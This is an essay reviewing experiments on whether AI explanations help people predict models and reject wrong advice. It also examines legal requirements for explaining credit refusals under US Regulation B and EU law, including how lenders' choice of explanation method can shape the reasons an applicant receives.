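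*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 experiments with attribution maps, concludes that automatic metrics cannot show whether a map is useful. This seems right for the metrics and tasks tried so far, but an explanation's correctness can still matter. In the one experiment that varied correctness by degrees, large losses of it harmed prediction.

Saliency maps can help people predict a model's output but still leave them far from understanding the model. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), the maps improved people's predictions of a network's output, but only to 60.7% accuracy.

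### Other forms of explanation

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether GPT-4's explanations of its own answers help people predict its other answers. Twenty-eight volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and then predicted its answer to a variation, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. When they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

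Hong and Roth report much larger gains, of about 15 and 30 percentage points, when two language models made the predictions instead of people. The volunteers achieved about 5% of the possible improvement, compared with at least 11% for the language models in Mayne and colleagues' experiment. The studies used different questions, and GPT-4 is now an old model, but the difference is a good reason not to replace human participants with language models.

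A counterfactual explanation can give one alternative (a point counterfactual), such as a floor area of 120 square metres, or a range (an interval counterfactual), such as 115 to 130 square metres. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared both types with feature importance scores and with no explanation. The 236 participants estimated house prices with the help of an AI.

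People given interval explanations made better estimates than people given none, and later chose more often to let the AI decide. Compared with no explanation, intervals reduced the error by 0.164 on the study's scale, which was statistically significant, and point counterfactuals reduced it by 0.123, which narrowly missed significance. The study found no significant difference between the types of explanation, so it doesn't establish that intervals are better, though the researchers call them clearly superior. None of the explanations significantly improved people's ability to predict the AI.

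Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, had 340 people predict how a network would classify wines or mushrooms. Each person saw a small decision tree, a weight for each feature, or a mixture. For mushrooms, with the explanation on the screen, people were right 78.7% of the time with rules and 65.6% with weights. For wines, with the explanation hidden, they were right 63.9% of the time with rules and 72.3% with weights. People seem to follow rules easily but have trouble remembering them.

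The participants also tried to reverse the network's decision by changing one feature. For wines, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules. Some of the failures probably occurred because the tree and the weights only approximated the network. A change that crossed a threshold in the tree might not cross the network's own. An applicant who followed such an explanation exactly could still be refused again.

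### Relying on wrong advice

When professionals use a system's advice, researchers need to measure separately how often they accept right advice and how often they overrule wrong advice. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, she accepts 68 of the right ones and overrules 8 of the 20 wrong ones, so she makes 76 correct decisions. Explanations make her more trusting, so she accepts 76 of the right ones and overrules only 6 of the wrong ones. Her total rises to 82, although she catches fewer of the system's mistakes. If the system were right in only 40 cases, the same rates of accepting and overruling would give her 58 correct decisions without explanations and 56 with them.

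Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians both good and bad AI advice in a randomised trial that the medical journal JAMA published in December 2023. According to Physician's Weekly (2023), each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be causes. Two of the nine came without AI predictions, to measure the clinician's normal accuracy. MDedge reports that 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

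*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (pslhub, 2023) reports that clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate when they saw a standard model's predictions and explanations than when they had no AI. Some of that gain may come from the predictions alone. A systematically biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reduce that loss.

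The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed a biased model relying on irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The students in the wolf and husky experiment did learn from a similar clue, but their task was to judge the classifier, and snow is easy to recognise as a bad reason. The clinicians were probably less inclined to examine the model because they had a patient to diagnose.

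In a newer experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance, the share of cases in which people accepted right advice or overruled wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But explanations again did not appear to help people overrule wrong advice. People did so 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The overall gain must therefore have come from people accepting right advice more often.

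Clinical studies have generally found similar results. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises them as showing that explanations change how much weight clinicians give advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. In one set of experiments on skin diseases, explanations made lay participants more likely to defer to the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. These studies don't show how judges or caseworkers would respond, but a caseworker who is new to a benefit may be closer to the lay participants than to the physicians.

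Some studies do report benefits from explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a study in which clinicians with explanations did better overall at agreeing with correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But as the loan officer's case shows, this kind of overall score can rise even if people get no better at rejecting bad advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports a gain from explanations, but its participants saw only correct advice, so it didn't test whether explanations help people reject bad advice.

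Professionals can also overcome bad advice without explanations. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases in which an AI's recommendations were often poor. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one 56.3% of the time. They would have done so 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the advice. Unaided physicians did so 47.1% of the time, which was not significantly different from the result with advice. The experiment varied the form of the advice and did not test explanations.

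### From one kind of success to another

Some trials find that explanations improve decisions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added, on a measure that gives equal weight to finding melanomas and recognising harmless moles. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

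Better decisions don't show that people understand the system. In a study by Röber and colleagues, participants made better price estimates with interval explanations but did not become significantly better at predicting the AI's output. They saw the AI's prediction while making their estimates, and it was usually more accurate than they were, so they could have improved just by keeping their estimates closer to it.

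Being able to predict what a system will do is not enough for good decisions either. A loan officer may know that a model refuses everyone from certain postcodes, but she can correct its mistakes only if she also knows that many of those applicants would repay. The clinicians in the JAMA trial had evidence of what the biased model relied on, but this did not protect them from being misled by it.

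Appropriate reliance, which means accepting right advice and overruling wrong advice, is the measure closest to deciding well. The two are the same when there are only two choices, such as granting or refusing a loan. With more choices, someone can rightly reject a bad treatment and still choose another bad one. In Sivaraman and colleagues' study, physicians given poor AI advice did much better when they chose a treatment close to the recommended one than when they chose one further away.

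Few experiments measure enough to trace these connections. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review, found only five studies that measured clinicians' performance, their decisions to accept or reject advice, and their attitudes together. Baer and colleagues propose varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately, which their own experiment could not do because the simulated AI was always right. A lender could run such an experiment with two models, one relying on income and the other on postcode, and give loan officers true explanations of some decisions and false ones of others. The lender could then compare how well the officers predict each model's decisions with how many of its mistakes they catch.

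## Explanations the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as Congress amended it in 1976, requires lenders to give reasons to people they refuse credit. The lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant, usually in a letter known as an adverse action notice. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires specific "principal reasons". Telling the applicant that she fell short of the lender's internal standards or of a qualifying score is not enough.

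*Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the regulation, requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system made the decision, the notice may name only factors that the system scored, and it must include every one that was a principal reason. The CFPB does not require a fixed number of reasons, but it thinks more than four are unlikely to help. The lender also need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. Like "distance" in the welfare benefit, such a reason does not tell the applicant whether her value was too high or too low.

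Under this interpretation, the notice must be true to the model, which is one side of the dispute over what an explanation must show. The lender must disclose the actual reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. The example given is the age of the applicant's car. A lender that named only factors related to repayment, as Haufe and colleagues would prefer, could break the rule. If a model used postcode to adjust salary for local prices, and this adjustment was a main cause of a refusal, the notice would have to mention postcode.

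### Withdrawn guidance and the 2026 rule

In 2022, the CFPB published a circular on how these duties apply to complex algorithms. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault's summary, a lender cannot excuse a breach by arguing that its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. A 2023 circular covered the proper use of the agency's sample notice forms. The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list.

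The withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), gives general reasons, including a new policy of issuing guidance only when it is necessary and reduces compliance burdens. It does not single out either circular as legally wrong. The CFPB also announced that it was cutting its enforcement to what statutes require, partly because other regulators and the states have overlapping powers.

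In April 2026, the CFPB issued a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, by the law firm Husch Blackwell, gives the effective date as 21 July. The rule removed the "effects test", under which a neutral lending policy could count as discrimination if it disproportionately harmed a protected group and had no legitimate justification. Lenders still may not treat people differently because of race or sex, or deliberately use a substitute such as postcode to do so.

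The 2026 rule does not amend the section on notices, and one of its revised comments restates the requirement to send a notice when a lender rejects someone for a special credit programme. The agency's overview of the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, still lists adverse action notices among its topics. So lenders must still give accurate reasons, but they have less official guidance on how to do this when they use machine learning, and the CFPB is doing less to enforce the requirement.

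NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the campaign group Better Markets has criticized the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The group says the office's AI framework ignores the risk of unfair lending when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons.

### Four factors and two reasons

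Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons. The bank later sought a patent on it. The procedure groups related features into factors that a notice could name, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the two risk scores among the factors, splitting any joint effect among them. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

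In the paper's example, a short credit history and high utilisation (using much of one's available credit) add 4 to an applicant's risk score only when they occur together. Delinquency (late payment) adds 3 on its own, and a record of credit inquiries adds 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk score if she corrects only this |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
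| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either credit history or utilisation would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If her credit record contained the wrong utilisation figure, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

The lender could instead rank the factors by the last column and name credit history and utilisation. That ranking is better for an applicant who can correct only one factor, but not for one who can correct two. Correcting both credit history and utilisation still lowers the score by only 4, because the penalty disappears as soon as she corrects one. Correcting delinquency and inquiries lowers it by 5.5. Correcting delinquency and either credit history or utilisation lowers it the most, by 7, but neither ranking selects that pair. If she needed a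 reduction of 6 to get the loan, she could correct everything on either notice and be refused again.

Shanklin and colleagues also give a counterexample to ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two factors is adverse, and both are adverse for this applicant. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so each factor gets zero, and the notice could omit what may be the main cause of the refusal. Shapley values give each factor half of the penalty, which may be enough to include both on the notice, but the notice still would not show that she has to correct both to remove the penalty.

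A counterfactual explanation could handle both examples, since it can list corrections that would together have led to approval. For the applicant who needs a reduction of 6, it could list utilisation and delinquency. But her short credit history contributed as much to the penalty as her utilisation. If both count as principal reasons, the lender must give both, even though she needs to correct only one of them. The most useful list of corrections may therefore omit a reason that the lender is required to give.

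In this example, the lender could avoid the difficulty by naming all four factors, which the official interpretation allows. That will not work for a model with many more factors. The interpretation also does not specify which ranking to use. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a notice does not have to report how much each factor contributed, so the rules give no particular reason to rank factors by their shares.

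A faithfulness test would not necessarily settle the matter either. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, among notices of the same length, the one chosen by the Wells Fargo procedure always scores best on a version of faithfulness correlation. A bank that used this version to check its notices would always get the best possible result, and the check would not reveal that the applicant's utilisation figure was wrong.

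### Compared with whom?

The reasons also depend on the reference applicant. The CFPB's official interpretation describes two acceptable methods for scoring systems. One names the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed. The other uses the average for all applicants. Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors and requires a total of 53:

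| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 12 | 20 | 21 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 15 | 22 |
| Income | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Total | 40 | 54 | 71 |

Compared with those who just passed, she is 8 points behind on utilisation, 5 on credit history and 1 on income, so a notice with two reasons names utilisation and credit history. Compared with all applicants, she is 9 points behind on utilisation, 12 on credit history and 10 on income, so the notice names credit history and income. Both notices are acceptable, but the second directs her to income, where she is almost level with those who just passed, and omits utilisation, where she is furthest behind them.

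Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the pass mark. The notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and to show the applicant where she fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure permits such a reference, but its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature. Few borrowers may fit that profile, and an applicant does not need to match it to get a loan.

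The official interpretation also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either example. A lender could run its own method alongside an official one and compare the reasons, which is the closest the American rules come to prescribing a test. But the interpretation does not define "substantially similar", and the official methods produced different notices for the applicant in the table.

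The comparison is even harder for models with joint effects. Both official methods require a separate score for each factor, as on a traditional scorecard. In the example of credit history and utilisation, the 4 points come from the two factors together. The lender has to decide how to divide them before it can apply either method, so neither method can show whether it divided them correctly.

### An evaluation of commercial tools

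*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) tested tools that lenders could use to produce such reasons. The study came from FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, and academics at Stanford. Seven technology companies, including Fiddler, H2O.ai and Zest AI, applied their tools to the same credit models, and the researchers added open-source tools.

The four shared models were a logistic regression, a small neural network, a larger neural network with hundreds of features, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Four of the companies also supplied models of their own. All the models were trained on real credit records from 2009 to 2017 from a representative sample of American consumers. The credit bureau that provided the data hid some feature names, which made it harder for the companies to use their knowledge of lending when building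 their models.

The researchers scored the tools on three qualities:

- fidelity, or how reliably a tool identified features related to the model's decisions
- consistency, or how far different tools identified the same features
- usability, or whether the information helped someone to do a task, such as improving an applicant's chance of approval

Blattner and colleagues applied these measures to adverse action notices, disparate impact (the subject of the effects test that the CFPB has since removed), and risk management when economic conditions change. In each area, some tools produced relevant information about the models, but no tool was best for every task. They conclude that much depends on how lenders and vendors set up and monitor the tools.

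Scoring consistency separately from fidelity was sensible, because a lender cannot treat agreement between tools as proof that their reasons are right, or disagreement as proof that one tool has malfunctioned. In the four-factor example, two tools that both rank factors by Shapley values would agree perfectly, and both would leave out utilisation. A tool using Shapley values and a tool using single corrections would have no reasons in common, even if each had calculated its own ranking exactly.

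The study is useful for designing an evaluation, but the products and models in it are several years old. It also tested tools on a shared dataset, not on the notices that lenders send to real applicants. To audit real notices, an auditor would need access to the lender's model, the applications and the reasons the lender gave. The auditor could then check whether each named factor had affected the score, and whether the notice had left out a factor with a larger effect.

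### The right to an explanation in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet used an automated assessment to rate her as not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was insufficient, but the agency disclosed nothing more, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

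CK went to another court, which appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to disclose. The expert's list included her personal data, the formula behind the score, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the agency should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

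The list of other scores matters because CK could not verify the formula from her own score alone. Suppose she scored 3, her values on four factors were 2, 4, 3 and 3, and the agency claimed to average them with equal weights. The average is 3, but a formula that used only the third factor would also give 3. With other people's values and scores, she could soon tell which formula the agency had used. But those are personal data, and disclosing them may reveal the trade secret.

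The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The Court did not simply adopt the expert's list. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), the company must describe the "procedure and principles" so that she can understand which of her data it used. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this explanation as a substitute for disclosing the algorithm. The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

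If the company believes the information contains a trade secret, it must submit the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. This may protect the company's secrets without letting it decide alone what to withhold, but the person affected may have to rely on someone else to check the explanation.

The European standard comes closer than the American one to requiring useful explanations. To test explanations against it, evaluators could give people an explanation of a refusal and ask which changes to their data would have altered the result. They could also plant an error in the data and see whether the explanation helps people find it and object. The explanation would also have to be accurate, because someone who misunderstands the basis of a decision cannot properly challenge it.

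Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right, which covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. A person has this right if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on her that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask whoever used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of its role and of the main elements of the decision. The right can therefore apply when a loan officer makes the final decision, whereas the GDPR provisions concern decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

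The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for Article 86. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The December 2027 date applies to credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties for high-risk systems, but it depends on the definition of those systems. A lawyer could argue either that the right already applies or that it has no effect until December 2027, so an applicant can rely on it with confidence only from then.

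### When the lender chooses the explanation

None of these laws prescribes a deletion test, a minimum faithfulness score or an experiment with applicants. Lenders therefore have considerable freedom to choose both the explanation and the way to check it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this freedom defeats the purpose of such laws. Their target is methods such as LIME and SHAP, which explain a model after someone has trained it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

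1. The lender and the refused applicant have opposing interests. She may want grounds for a complaint, and the lender may want to avoid one.
2. The lender chooses the explanation method and its settings, including the reference applicant.
3. Different choices can produce different explanations of the same decision.
4. There is no ground truth to show which explanation is right.
5. The lender can therefore choose the explanation that suits it, and the applicant cannot prove it wrong.

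The four-factor example shows how much discretion the lender has over which reasons to give. One ranking lists delinquency and inquiries, and the other lists credit history and utilisation. Both describe the same model and are calculated correctly. A lender that knew its utilisation data was unreliable would have a motive to choose the first ranking.

The same freedom could weaken protection against discrimination. Shanklin and colleagues explain that Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to state their reasons. This deterrent does not work if a lender can refuse someone because of a protected characteristic and then name an innocuous factor that also contributed.

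The fourth step of the argument is the most debatable. Shanklin and colleagues hold that an explanation can be true or false once it makes a definite claim about the model. If the law required a notice to list the factors that, corrected one at a time, would lower the risk score most, the notice listing delinquency and inquiries would be wrong, and anyone with access to the model could prove it. But Regulation B does not specify the claim this precisely, so the argument is stronger against the present rules than against every rule a legislature could write.

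A regulator could also make lenders commit to a method and a reference before they see any applications. This would stop them from choosing a different method for each applicant, but a lender could still try several methods on past refusals and commit to the one whose explanations included postcode least often. To prevent that, the regulator would have to choose the method itself, or require the lender to justify its choice and report what the alternatives would have shown.

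Another reply is that lenders should use models simple enough to read. That would remove much of the uncertainty about what the model computed and, for a model that only adds up points, the problem of dividing joint effects. Lenders would still have to choose a reference, since even the completely transparent three-factor scorecard produced two different notices depending on the reference. An applicant who could see the whole scorecard would not need to rely on either notice, but lenders may object, as Dun & Bradstreet did, that showing it would reveal a trade secret.

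Bordt and colleagues call for a more explicit discussion of what explanations are supposed to achieve, because other measures may achieve it better. A regulator could detect discrimination by comparing a model's decisions on applications that differ only in a protected characteristic or a likely substitute for it. A lender could help applicants find errors by showing them their data. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 a Colorado law will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or a new account, and to give them a way to correct mistakes.

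Under such a law, the applicant with the wrong utilisation figure could find the mistake even if her notice named only delinquency and inquiries. But she might have to search hundreds of entries, so an accurate list of reasons would still help her know where to look first.
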